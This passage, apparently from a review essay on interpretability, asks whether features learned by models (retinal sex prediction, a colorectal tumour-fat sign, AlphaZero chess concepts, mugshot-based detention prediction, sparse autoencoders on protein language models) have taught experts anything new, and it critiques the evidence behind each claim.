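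men: 139.5 / (139.5 + 91.4 + 40.3) ≈ 0.51

women: 149.2 / (149.2 + 105.6 + 51.9) ≈ 0.49

Men's retinas look redder than women's because they contain less green and blue, not more red. Yamashita and colleagues suggest that the cause is the choroid, a layer of blood vessels behind the retina. It is thinner in men, which makes its large red vessels easier to see.

The women's discs were also more oval, and the main artery running up towards the temple passed closer to the macula. Yamashita and colleagues attribute both differences to the shape of the eyeball. Women's eyes are narrower than men's eyes of the same length, which would tilt the disc and bring the arteries closer together.

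Delavari and colleagues object that the study tested about 40 measurements without correcting for the number of tests. A Bonferroni correction for 39 tests lowers the significance threshold to 0.05 / 39, or about 0.0013. Several colour differences are still significant, with p-values below 0.001, but the artery's angle (p = 0.01) and the disc's shape (p = 0.039) are not.

A larger study of people over 40 on the Japanese island of Kumejima has since answered much of this objection. In 838 men and 815 women, the same group again found greener retinas, more oval discs and smaller artery angles in women. The AUROC rose slightly, to 0.80. A follow-up on the same population, *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters and body height* (2024), turned the measurements into a score for how masculine a retina looks. Within each sex, people with more masculine retinas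 tended to have longer eyes. This supports the idea that the size and shape of the eye account for part of the difference between men's and women's retinas.

### Which of these does a network use?

In a reply with the same title as the first Japanese study, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) trained a network to identify sex from UK Biobank photographs, and it was 82.9% accurate. Before training, they evened out differences in colour by subtracting a blurred copy from each photograph. Colour therefore can't be essential, although a network trained on the original photographs may still use it.

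To find out which parts of the retina the network used, the researchers moved a grey square across each photograph and recorded how the network's score changed. Covering the area around the optic disc had a strong effect in 80% of 120 photographs, and covering the centre of the macula did in about half. They then marked the disc and the fovea, the centre of the macula, in 15,000 photographs, but neither the size of these areas nor the distance between them separated the sexes well. After looking through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified with high confidence, they noticed the angles between the vessels leaving the disc, and measurements confirmed that these angles were linked to sex.

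The team also used the network to test a genetic explanation. Most women have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one of them off at random, which might leave a patchy pattern among the light-sensitive cells. People with Turner syndrome who have only one X chromosome should lack this pattern, so a network that relied on it should classify them as male. The network classified 33 of 36 as female, which rules out the pattern as the main basis for its predictions.

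Betzler and colleagues tested their network in Singapore on 649 photographs that did not include the optic disc, and the AUROC was 0.69. They conclude that the disc is the main structure the network uses. The drop is smaller than it looks, because the network already scored only 0.85 for younger people and 0.76 for older ones on photographs of the outer retina, most of which did show the disc. Photographs without the disc were also rare in the training data, which may partly explain the lower score. And 0.69 is still well above chance, so some of the information must lie outside the disc. Betzler and colleagues also cite Kim and colleagues, whose network in South Korea did worse when they digitally erased either the fovea or the vessels.

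In a 2021 study by Korot and colleagues, the network identified sex correctly in 69.4% of eyes with disease at the fovea and 85.4% of eyes without it. This suggests that the fovea matters, but patients with diseased eyes may also differ in age or in how clear their photographs are. The team's saliency maps highlighted the disc and the large vessels, but they were made with XRAI, the method whose maps barely depended on the trained weights in the tests on X-rays. The network was also right for 77% of 714 photographs that specialists had judged too poor to grade, so it can't depend entirely on fine detail.

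According to Delavari and colleagues, Ilanchezian and colleagues built the restriction into the network itself by using a BagNet, which scores small patches of an image separately and adds up the results. The scores show how much evidence each patch contributed, without a separate saliency method. The optic disc provided most of the evidence for "male" and the macula most of the evidence for "female". A BagNet can't compare distant parts of the retina, so it must rely on features visible within a patch, such as colour, texture or the edge of the disc. Ilanchezian and colleagues could not identify the specific features.

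### Making a retina look more male or more female

Another approach is to alter a photograph until the network changes its answer, and then compare it with the original. Delavari and colleagues took a network trained on 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes and adjusted the pixels of real photographs step by step to make its output more strongly male or female. The "male" versions acquired thick tubes resembling blood vessels and a sharper optic disc, while in the "female" versions the disc faded. The network's AUROC was only 0.66 on one test set and 0.73 on another, far below Google's 0.97, probably because it had so little training data.

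Such images can contain features that no real eye has, because nothing forces them to look realistic. Newer methods therefore use a second network that generates plausible images. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) applied such a network to several kinds of medical image, including retinal photographs, and had a panel of experts review each change that affected a prediction. *Exploring Healthy Retinal Aging with Deep Learning* (2023) edited cross-sectional scans of the retina to show how the same eye might look at another age or in a person of the other sex, and the changes with age agreed with earlier findings. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals* (2025) extends the approach to eye diseases. People still have to describe the changes, and their descriptions may be wrong.

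Delavari and colleagues took that problem seriously. They turned their impressions into 14 specific hypotheses, such as "the optic disc is larger in men", and measured each feature in 100 new photographs. They counted nine significant differences and retested them in another 400 photographs, with a correction for the number of tests. Five held:

| Feature in men | Difference in first test | Difference in retest |
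|---|---|---|
| More points where vessels branch or end | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| Darker ring around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Greater total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| More vessel area in the upper quarter nearest the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 |

The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much people vary. They shrank so much because a small first test tends to pick out features whose differences are exaggerated by chance in that sample. The difference in optic disc size, which had seemed one of the clearest signs at 0.71, fell to 0.12 and failed the later test.

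The last two features in the table were barely significant, with corrected p-values of 0.045 and 0.048. The 500 photographs seem to come from fewer than 400 people, so some pairs show both eyes of the same person, which makes p-values smaller than they should be. The paper's own table shows ten significant differences in the first test, not nine. The tenth, the area of vessels in the macula, is missing from the retest.

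The team then showed people pairs of photographs, one from a man and one from a woman, and asked them to pick the man's. Before training, 26 ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time and 31 people with no experience were right 52.0% of the time, no better than guessing. After about 15 minutes of instruction and practice, the scores rose to 65.9% and 66.2%. The share of pairs judged correctly is equivalent to an AUROC, so people had reached about 0.66, close to the network's score.

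People practised on 50 pairs and saw the correct answer after each, so they may have picked up clues that weren't on the list of features. The experiment can't rule this out, because every group that practised had first learned the list. In an earlier online quiz, Dieck and colleagues taught people to use vessel angles, and the average score was only 54%. That quiz showed one photograph at a time, and a score of 66% on pairs corresponds to about 61% on single photographs. The gap between the two experiments is therefore about 7 percentage points, not 12.

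### How much of the accuracy is explained?

The colour around the optic disc is the best-supported difference. Both Japanese studies found less green light in men, and Delavari and colleagues, who tested their hypotheses in Vancouver, also found that the ring around the disc was darker in men. This largely matches what Yamashita and colleagues had published three years earlier, although Delavari and colleagues present it as a new feature. The agreement is more valuable than novelty would be, because one group started from a network's internals and the other from clinical measurements. Studies from Japan and Britain also support the differences in vessel angles, although the studies did not all measure the same angles.

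The evidence that men have more vessel branches comes only from Vancouver, and eye length might explain some of the difference. Men's eyes are longer on average, and a camera with a fixed angle of view captures a slightly larger area of retina in a longer eye. Delavari and colleagues did not adjust for eye length.

None of these signs is strong. With a difference of 0.30 standard deviations, a randomly chosen man has more branching points than a randomly chosen woman in about 58% of pairs, which is an AUROC of 0.58. If the five features in the table were independent, their combined difference would be

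√(0.30² + 0.27² + 0.24² + 0.21² + 0.19²) ≈ 0.55

which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65. The real figure is probably lower, since three of the five measure nearly the same thing. The Japanese measurements do better, and their AUROC of 0.80 amounts to a separation of about 1.2 standard deviations. Google's 0.97 needs about 2.7. The known signs therefore provide less than half of the separation, and even this comparison assumes that the different populations are equally easy to classify.

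Some of the networks' accuracy may also come from features other than the known signs. Yamashita and colleagues never examined a network, and Delavari and colleagues did not test whether altering a sign, such as by darkening the ring around the disc, would change their network's output. Testing each sign this way would show how much it contributes.

Some of the missing information may concern depth. In *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021) trained networks on photographs and on optical coherence tomography, which scans the layers of the retina. The AUROC for sex was 0.80 with photographs, 0.84 with single cross-sections and 0.90 with three-dimensional scans. A photograph may also reflect the thickness of these layers, for instance through colour, in ways that people can't easily see.

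Recent work has mostly moved on from explaining the differences between male and female retinas to using them. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) trained a network to predict sex in people with retinas damaged by diabetes. According to Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Specialized AI could elevate diabetes related blindness risk prevention* (2026), the researchers matched men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of the disease, so the network could not identify sex through any of these. It did at least as well as earlier networks trained on small sets of healthy eyes, which may mean that the disease looks different in men and women. But the studies used photographs from different sources, so the comparison is only suggestive. In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension,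 diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) examine whether their masculinity score is linked to these three factors. A University of Toronto project to explain how networks recognise sex in the retina began in September 2023, and UK Biobank still lists it as current.

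## Have experts learned anything new from a model's features?

If a model has found a real pattern that people can see, people who study examples of it should learn to recognise it in new cases, as some did when trained to tell a person's sex from retinal images. If the pattern is also new to them, they should be unable to recognise it before training. Researchers have tried versions of this test with bowel cancer images, chess positions and mugshots.

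People can learn to spot almost any visible pattern, so being able to learn one doesn't show that it matters. Its link to the outcome needs separate evidence. In the cancer study below, one of the ten groups of images that best reproduced the model's scores contained out-of-focus regions, which anyone could learn to recognise without learning anything about cancer.

### Tumour cells next to fat

After surgery for bowel cancer, pathologists examine thin, stained slices of the tumour under a microscope. Some patients with stage II cancer, which has not reached the lymph nodes as stage III has, benefit from chemotherapy, but doctors find it hard to tell which ones. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a network on slides from a hospital in Graz, Austria, to predict who would die of the disease. Its AUROC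 for death within five years was 0.70 on 1,239 other patients from the same years and 0.69 on 738 later ones. Nine standard facts from the patients' records, such as age and how deep the tumour had grown, explained only 18% of the variation in the network's scores.

To find out what explained the rest, the team used a second network, trained to detect whether ordinary photographs look alike, to turn 100,000 small patches of tumour into lists of numbers. A standard algorithm then sorted the patches into 200 clusters of similar appearance. The team calculated what percentage of each patient's tumour fell into each cluster and fitted a linear formula that predicted the survival network's score from these percentages. With all 200 clusters, the formula reached an R² of 0.73 in the first test group and 0.80 in the second. With the ten most useful clusters, it reached 0.57 and 0.61. The clusters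 therefore came from the second network, and the team used the survival network's scores to identify which ones mattered without examining its internals.

One cluster, which the team called the *tumour adipose feature*, showed small clumps of tumour cells next to fat. Most of these cells had lost the structure of normal tissue. The survival network gave these patches an average risk score of 2.76, while the next-highest cluster scored 0.97. Patches that showed tumour cells inside small vessels, a well-known danger sign, scored 1.03. The percentage of a tumour that fell into this cluster predicted death with an AUROC of 0.66 in the first test group and 0.68 in the second, nearly as well as the whole network. However, the team explored the clusters only after running the network on both test groups, and all the patients came from one hospital.

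Wulczyn and colleagues then checked whether people could recognise the feature. Two pathologists and three non-pathologists, all co-authors, studied 50 examples, practised on 50 more patches with feedback and judged 200 new ones. The pathologists agreed with the clustering algorithm on 87.0% and 90.5% of the patches, and the other three on 90.0% to 95.5%, so recognising the feature evidently takes no special expertise.

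Half of the 200 patches contained the feature, which made the test easier than real work. If only 20 of every 1,000 patches in a tumour contained it, a pathologist who was right 90% of the time would find 18 of the 20 but also mark 98 of the others by mistake. Pathologists therefore need rules for scoring a whole tumour. L'Imperio and colleagues studied the feature with pathologists in 2023, and according to the review *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers*, this follow-up showed that pathologists can learn it.

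Pathologists already knew that a bowel tumour reaches the surrounding fat once it has grown through the muscle of the bowel wall, and that deeper tumours are more dangerous. The new feature might therefore have been an indirect measure of depth, but it still predicted survival among patients whose tumours were all in the same depth category. Pathologists also knew that a ragged, infiltrating edge is a bad sign, and Wulczyn and colleagues admit that their feature looks a lot like one. Another known bad sign is *budding*, in which single cells or clumps of up to four break away from the tumour. The team could not adjust for budding across all patients, but on a sample of marked slides, patches with budding had average scores of only 0.10 to 0.33, so the network was not simply reacting to budding.

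The main objection to the discovery is that people made almost the same one without a model. Later in 2021, a group of pathologists published *Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA)*, which describes a pattern they had noticed during routine diagnosis. At the advancing edge of aggressive tumours, cancer cells often lie in the fat without any reaction from the surrounding tissue. For bowel and stomach cancer, they require at least five tumour cells to touch fat cells directly, a threshold they chose to distinguish SARIFA from tumour budding. They present SARIFA as a prognostic marker that costs almost nothing, because it uses slides that every hospital already makes. In a later review, they call SARIFA and the model's feature "very similar but not identical".

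People using microscopes had already described nearly the same sign, so discovering it did not require a neural network. Their earlier description also makes the network's finding harder to dismiss as a quirk of one dataset. Nobody yet knows why the sign is linked to worse outcomes. Wulczyn and colleagues suggest that fat cells may help the tumour, or that the fat reflects obesity or inflammatory bowel disease.

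Research has since combined the two approaches, for example in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (2024). *Deep learning-based H&E-derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* (2026) examines how well the pathologists' sign, tumour depth and lymph nodes together predict whether a network classifies risk as high or low. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* (2023), which used slides from Graz and Stanford, tested machine-learned tissue features on outside data and found them linked to spread to the lymph nodes even after adjustment for known clinical variables.

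### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. It combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that the best human players lack.

They represented each idea, or *concept*, as a direction v in the network's internal activity. For a given position, they compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with others that it had examined and rejected. If z⁺ is the activity at some step of the chosen continuation and z⁻ the activity at the same step of a rejected one, the direction must satisfy

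v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every step. This means that the concept is at least as strong along the chosen path. For plans that prevent something, the inequality is reversed. Many directions meet these conditions, so the team took the one with the smallest ‖v‖₁, the sum of the sizes of its entries, which tends to set most entries to zero. To avoid elementary ideas, they used only positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

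Most of the resulting directions were useless or applied to a single position, so the team filtered them, first by whether the concept could be taught. For each concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of the concept's positions and tested it on the rest. In the examples they show, it improved far more than a version trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

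The second filter was novelty. The team ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network, and extracted the main directions of activity for each set. They then measured how well each set of directions could rebuild the concept:

novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

Suppose the concept is the direction (0.6, 0.8), the human games supply only the direction (1, 0), and AlphaZero's games supply only (0, 1). Reconstructing the concept from the human games misses the 0.8, for a squared error of 0.64. Reconstructing it from AlphaZero's games misses the 0.6, for a squared error of 0.36. The novelty score is the difference, 0.28. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every number of directions the team allowed in the reconstruction. This filter removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates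 survived both filters.

The novelty filter is fairly weak. It compares positions that occur in games, and a plan that every grandmaster knows but rarely has a chance to play could pass it. The stronger test was to show the concepts to grandmasters. The four who took part were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's analysis of the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The paper gives percentages without saying which player is which, and the numbers of puzzles imply these counts:

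| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

All four improved, but the fourth player's gain is a single puzzle, and nearly half of the total gain comes from the first player.

In the first puzzle for one concept, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square where it provokes Black into pushing a pawn, then retreats it to a square it could have reached directly. The grandmaster played the bishop straight to that second square, and after seeing the analysis called AlphaZero's move "clever". Schut and colleagues concede that strong players already know this kind of provocation, but they consider the follow-up possibly new. In one line, White gives up the queen for two lesser pieces and continues developing, which works only because the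 pawn's advance has weakened Black's king. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the training and two of four afterwards.

The training seems to have failed with another concept, about valuing space over material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the training, but in a later puzzle rejected the right move because it seemed to leave Black a pawn ahead.

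The study's most serious weakness is that it had no comparison group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, as the team acknowledges that difficulty varied. The players may also have learned something general about the test, for instance that the natural-looking move is usually wrong. A comparison group could have studied AlphaZero's analysis of random positions for the same length of time and then taken the same final test. The team made this comparison for the artificial student but not for the players. A large trial is hardly possible with so few players at this level, but each grandmaster could also have solved new puzzles on concepts they had not studied, as a comparison.

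The study also measured whether the players chose AlphaZero's moves, not whether their results in games improved. This measure may understate what they learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

### Why judges jail some defendants

A model can also be trained on people's decisions, and any finding read from it is then a claim about those people. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides within a day or two whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. By law this decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or commit another offence. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) trained a network to predict these decisions in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, from the defendant's mug shot alone.

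The network's AUROC was only 0.625, but judges' detention decisions are hard to predict from any information. The face accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest predicted chance of detention 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The gap between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was just 4.8 points. The network predicted what judges do, so these results don't show that a face reveals who is dangerous.

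To find out what in the face mattered, Ludwig and Mullainathan first tried a saliency map on age, a trait everyone understands. It highlighted almost the whole face, so they altered faces instead. They trained one network to generate artificial mug shots that a second network, trained to detect fakes, would classify as real. They then changed an artificial face in small steps that raised or lowered the predicted chance of detention, while the generator kept the result realistic. In one pair, the prediction was 13% for one version of a man and 41% for the other.

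To avoid reading their own ideas into the pictures, the researchers paid strangers to interpret them. The strangers guessed which face in each pair had the higher prediction, learned the right answer after each guess, and finally described the difference. As a check, the researchers first used faces that differed in predicted age. The strangers picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

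In the detention task, 54 people started near chance but were right 67% of the time after 30 pairs. On pairs of real mug shots, people were right only 51.4% of the time. Nearly 40% of the 54 named the same trait, how *well-groomed* the person looked. The researchers then retrained the network on detained and released defendants matched for grooming and skin tone, made new pairs and asked another 52 people. About 22% of their comments described how *heavy-faced* the person was. A separate group of 343 people rated real mug shots for each trait. Judges more often released defendants who looked well-groomed or heavy-faced. The average detention rate was 23.3%, and it was 2.0 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in grooming and 2.8 points lower for each standard deviation increase in how heavy-faced the defendant looked.

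The evidence is better for a heavy face than for grooming. The link with a heavy face barely changed when Ludwig and Mullainathan accounted for age, sex, race, skin tone, facial traits from earlier psychology, people's guesses about the judge's decision, and the other new trait. The link with grooming fell by half and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The researchers questioned 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society to test whether the traits were new to people who know the courts. When asked how judges decide, the staff talked about criminal records and judges' misunderstandings of the law. The only aspect of appearance they mentioned was race. The staff then looked at pairs of real mug shots, guessed which defendant the judge had jailed and said what they thought mattered in the photographs. A few mentioned grooming, and one mentioned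 something like a heavy face.

A second test compared the staff's guesses with the network's predictions. The guesses explained 1.65% of the variation in judges' decisions, the predictions explained 1.66%, and the two together explained 3.38%, about the sum of both. Combining them would have added little if the staff and the network had relied on the same clues, so the staff seem to have used different information. The guesses overlapped more with the two named traits. Guesses and traits together explained 2.46%, less than the 2.96% sum of their separate contributions. All these figures are rough because there were only 360 guesses.

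The finding that a tidy appearance helps in court may not be new. In the interviews, people who deal with judges for a living didn't mention it unprompted, which is some evidence that it is new. But some of them did name it when shown photographs, and 15 people are too few to show that the profession doesn't know about it. The heavy face is the more surprising of the two traits.

The other serious objection is that perhaps neither trait influences judges. Poor grooming could be a sign of poverty or drug use, for example, which a judge might learn about in other ways. The links remained after the researchers adjusted for these, although they measured poverty only by asking people to judge it from the photographs. They also ran an experiment in which members of the public played the judge and saw faces altered at random. The participants were more likely to jail the less groomed and less heavy-faced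 versions, so appearance alone can sway people. Finding out whether it sways real judges would take an experiment in real courts. Ludwig and Mullainathan agree, and present the traits as hypotheses worth testing in this way.

### New to whom?

The three teams meant different things by "new". Wulczyn and colleagues called their feature potentially novel because it gave information about survival that standard records did not. That makes it useful to doctors, but records contain only part of what pathologists notice, and the team did not survey pathologists about whether they had already seen it. Schut and colleagues compared their concepts with a collection of human games. Grandmasters also missed three-quarters of AlphaZero's moves on their first attempts, which is better evidence, although a move can be hard to find without resting on a new idea. Only Ludwig and Mullainathan asked practitioners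 what they knew, but they asked people who work on the defendants' side and no judges.

Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that their face-morphing method can find only traits that people have words for. The chess study avoided that limit by teaching through examples, but it produced no statement that anyone else could check. The grandmasters may each have taken a different idea from the puzzles, and another player would have to work through the same puzzles to learn those ideas.

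## Do features of protein models show unknown biology?

It is easier to check whether a finding about proteins is new than one about chess or judges, because public databases record much of what biologists know about individual proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a shape that lets it do a job, such as speeding up a chemical reaction. Several groups have fitted sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to models of these chains and compared the features with the databases. The features they could identify mostly correspond to known biology, and the claims of discovery concern the others.

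### How a protein language model learns

A *protein language model* is a transformer that treats each amino acid as a word. During training, a program hides some amino acids in a chain, and the model assigns a probability to each possible amino acid for each gap. The loss for a gap is −log p, where p is the probability assigned to the correct amino acid, so raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the loss from 0.69 to 0.11.

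Protein language models are trained without being told what any protein does. But evolution tends to preserve the amino acids that a protein needs, and amino acids that depend on each other tend to change together. For example, two cysteines can form a *disulfide bond* that ties distant parts of the chain together, so one cysteine is a clue to where the other is. *InterPLM* cites evidence that protein language models mainly store such patterns of joint change and have not learned the physics of proteins. Biologists were already extracting these patterns by lining up the sequences of related proteins and applying ordinary statistics. A discovery from a protein model therefore has to go beyond what sequence comparison can find.

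Simon and Zou studied the smallest version of the model ESM-2, which has about 8 million weights in six layers. Each layer uses 320 numbers to describe each amino acid in a protein. For each layer, they trained 20 SAEs on a sample of five million proteins and kept the one that best matched known biology. The chosen SAE rewrites the 320 numbers as 10,240 features, most of them zero. Each feature has a value at every position in the protein, so one can see where it is active.

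### Matching features to known biology

Simon and Zou took known biology from Swiss-Prot, a database of proteins with labels that curators have reviewed. A label might mark an amino acid that binds a metal, or a stretch that forms a kinase domain (a domain is a section of a protein with its own structure or function). They used 50,000 proteins and 433 kinds of label, which they call concepts. Each layer had over four million pairs of feature and concept, so they looked for matches in half of the proteins and checked them in the other half.

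They scored each pair by precision and recall. Precision is the share of a feature's active positions that lie inside the concept. Recall would normally be the share of the concept's positions that the feature covers, but this penalises features for being specific. One feature marks just two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision was perfect, but its ordinary recall was 0.011. Simon and Zou therefore counted a domain as found if the feature was active anywhere in it, which raised the recall to 1. The two numbers combine into

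F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For this feature, F1 is 0.02 with ordinary recall and 1 with theirs.

A feature matched a concept if F1 was above 0.5 in both halves of the data. This standard is lenient because a feature that activates in every instance of a domain needs a precision of just over one third, so almost two thirds of its activity can lie outside the concept. For example, three features matched the barrel-shaped part of a family of bacterial transport proteins, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Only the first was specific to that family, while the other two responded to barrel-shaped proteins in general.

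In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a concept, compared with at most 46 single neurons (the model's own 320 numbers). The features covered up to 143 different concepts, and the neurons covered 15. The raw counts of matches overstate the SAE's advantage because it has 32 times as many units. As a share of units, 25% of the features matched, compared with 14% of the neurons. But the number of units can't fully explain the difference, because the SAEs from the randomised model matched none of these concepts.

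Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, then described 1,200 features. For each one, it received the database entries of about 40 proteins, along with where and how strongly the feature was active in them. It wrote a description and used it to predict the feature's highest activation in other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.72. This is a useful test of whether a description names the right proteins but a poor test of whether it names the right site, because Claude predicted only one number per protein and a description with the right family and the wrong site could pass. Claude also had the database entries of the new proteins, and for a well-studied family, the name alone may be enough to predict the activation.

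### What an unlabelled feature can mean

Across all six layers, fewer than 20% of the features matched a Swiss-Prot concept. The rest may include very little unknown biology. When Simon and Zou scored the features, they left out Swiss-Prot's labels for DNA-binding regions and for the stretches of protein that cross a cell membrane, so a feature that detected either one perfectly could have counted as unmatched. A feature that simply responds to the amino acid glycine would also have counted as unmatched. One unmatched feature detects the hexapeptide beta helix, a coil built from repeats of six amino acids. Biologists had already named this structure, but Swiss-Prot has no label for it.

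The more promising cases are features that match a concept but are also active in a few proteins without its label. The scoring rules count these activations as errors, but the curators may have missed a label, or the feature may be detecting something related that nobody has described, or something irrelevant.

The clearest example in *InterPLM* concerns the *Nudix box*, a short pattern in enzymes that break down certain relatives of the building blocks of DNA. It holds the metal ions that the reaction needs. Biologists write it as

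GX₅EX₇REUXEEXGU

where X is any amino acid, U is a bulky, water-repelling one, and the other letters each stand for a particular amino acid. One feature is active at a single position in this box. Every protein that activated it strongly had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot except one, B2GFH1. The sequence around the active position in B2GFH1 looked much like the labelled boxes. Simon and Zou then looked the protein up in InterPro, a separate database that sorts proteins by known families and sites, and found a Nudix motif listed there. InterPro confirms only that the motif is somewhere in the protein, but together with the similar sequence this is convincing.

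The InterPro entry also shows that the finding was not new. The feature identified a motif that was missing from one database but already listed in InterPro. In a second example, a feature was active across about 80 amino acids of a protein that lacked the label for peptidase S1, a family of protein-cutting enzymes, but InterPro listed that domain too.

The third example has no such confirmation. It concerns bacterial enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. In one of them, a feature is active right next to the sites where, according to Swiss-Prot, the enzyme holds the sugar's carrier molecule and a magnesium ion. Most of the other enzymes that activate the feature have no such sites marked in Swiss-Prot, so Simon and Zou suggest looking for them in the corresponding places, though they say this would need further validation. Even if an experiment confirmed every site, biologists would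 have learned that more members of a known family have a known kind of site. That would help people studying those enzymes, but it would not reveal an unknown motif.

Outside reviewers of the preprint on PREreview point out that BLAST, a standard program that searches for similar sequences, could probably have supplied the missing labels in all three examples. They ask why B2GFH1 had no label, and whether the enzymes in the third example are just close relatives. Related proteins share many positions by descent, whether or not those positions have a function, so a feature that is active at the same place in a hundred close relatives has much less support than a hundred independent examples would give it. In the preprint, Simon and Zou compared their features with neurons and with the randomised model, but not with a sequence search.

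The revised abstract of *InterPLM*, published in *Nature Methods* in 2025, reports that a version of ESM-2 with 650 million weights captures substantially more concepts. It still calls the new finds "potentially new protein motifs". The word "potentially" is right because a database can confirm a missing label but not a motif that nobody has described.

Some short protein motifs probably remain undiscovered. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the main database for animals, plants and other complex organisms contained only about 350 by 2025. The traditional way of finding one is slow, because biologists must first identify regions of different proteins that do the same job and then line them up to see what they share. With an SAE, researchers start with a candidate pattern and then work out what it does.

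### Two other early studies

Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) also trained SAEs on ESM-2 in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, a project known as InterProt. They found that the model represents a protein with a mixture of generic features and features specific to one family. They went beyond database labels by fitting linear probes to the features to predict properties such as a protein's heat tolerance and its location in the cell. The probes picked out sequence signals that biologists already knew to be responsible for these properties. Some features that helped the predictions had no known function, and they suggest that these may reflect unknown mechanisms.

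A feature linked to a measurable property is a better lead than one that merely lacks a label. But features specific to one protein family are a likely confounder. If most of the heat-resistant proteins in a dataset come from a few families, a feature that activates on one of those families will predict heat resistance without marking anything that makes a protein stable, and a probe can't distinguish it from a feature that does.

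Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, used SAEs and *transcoders*, which are similar networks trained to imitate what one layer of a model does to its input. They compared the resulting features with the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what proteins do, and had Claude label them. According to MIT's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, the method expands a representation from 480 numbers to 20,000. The features were easier to interpret than the model's neurons and most often encoded the protein's family or a broad function, such as a metabolic process. Gujral expects people to learn new biology by examining the insides of these models, but only once the models are much more powerful.

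### Changing a feature to test its label

If a feature's label is right, raising the feature's activity should change the model's predictions as the label implies. Simon and Zou tested this using the pattern in collagen, where every third amino acid is glycine. Three features are active on glycines repeated at this interval. The researchers gave ESM-2 a chain of seven amino acids, with glycine at the second position and the fifth hidden, and raised the three features only at the visible glycine. The model then gave glycine a higher probability at the hidden position, three along from the visible one. Features that respond to glycine in general affected only the position where the researchers raised them. In longer chains with several hidden positions, the effect of the three features faded by about the fifth hidden position.

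This is a good test because the label predicted a change at a position nobody had directly altered. But it covered only a few short sequences, and it used a repeat that is easy to see in collagen's sequence. Simon and Zou chose the repeat because they could measure the result easily. They have no comparable test for the binding sites.

Later experiments have steered models towards more useful properties. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied SAEs to the larger ESM-2 model that underlies the structure predictor ESMFold, and used features to alter ESMFold's predicted structures. *Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns* raised the predicted activity of new enzymes by fixing some features at chosen values, or removing them, while a model generated the sequences. Both effects were on predictions, and an enzyme with higher predicted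 activity may still be inactive in a test tube.

*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, comes closer to real proteins because it uses deep mutational scans, in which a laboratory makes many versions of a protein, typically with one amino acid changed in each, and measures how well each version works. The more positions at which a change silenced a feature, the more function the protein had lost in the laboratory, even though the features had been fitted without these measurements. So the features track something that matters to the protein. However, these features already matched labels such as "ATP binding site", and the experiments were not designed to test them. The same comparison would be more interesting for features without a label.

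### Newer models

On 27 May 2026, the research organisation Biohub released ESMC, a protein language model trained on about 2.8 billion sequences. According to slides on the accompanying paper by Seungwoo Yoo, this is about 56 times the data used to train ESM-2. The main SAE has 16,384 features, of which 64 can be active at once. A team of GPT-5 agents proposes a description of each feature, tests it on held-out proteins and revises it, which is more careful than asking a language model for a description once.

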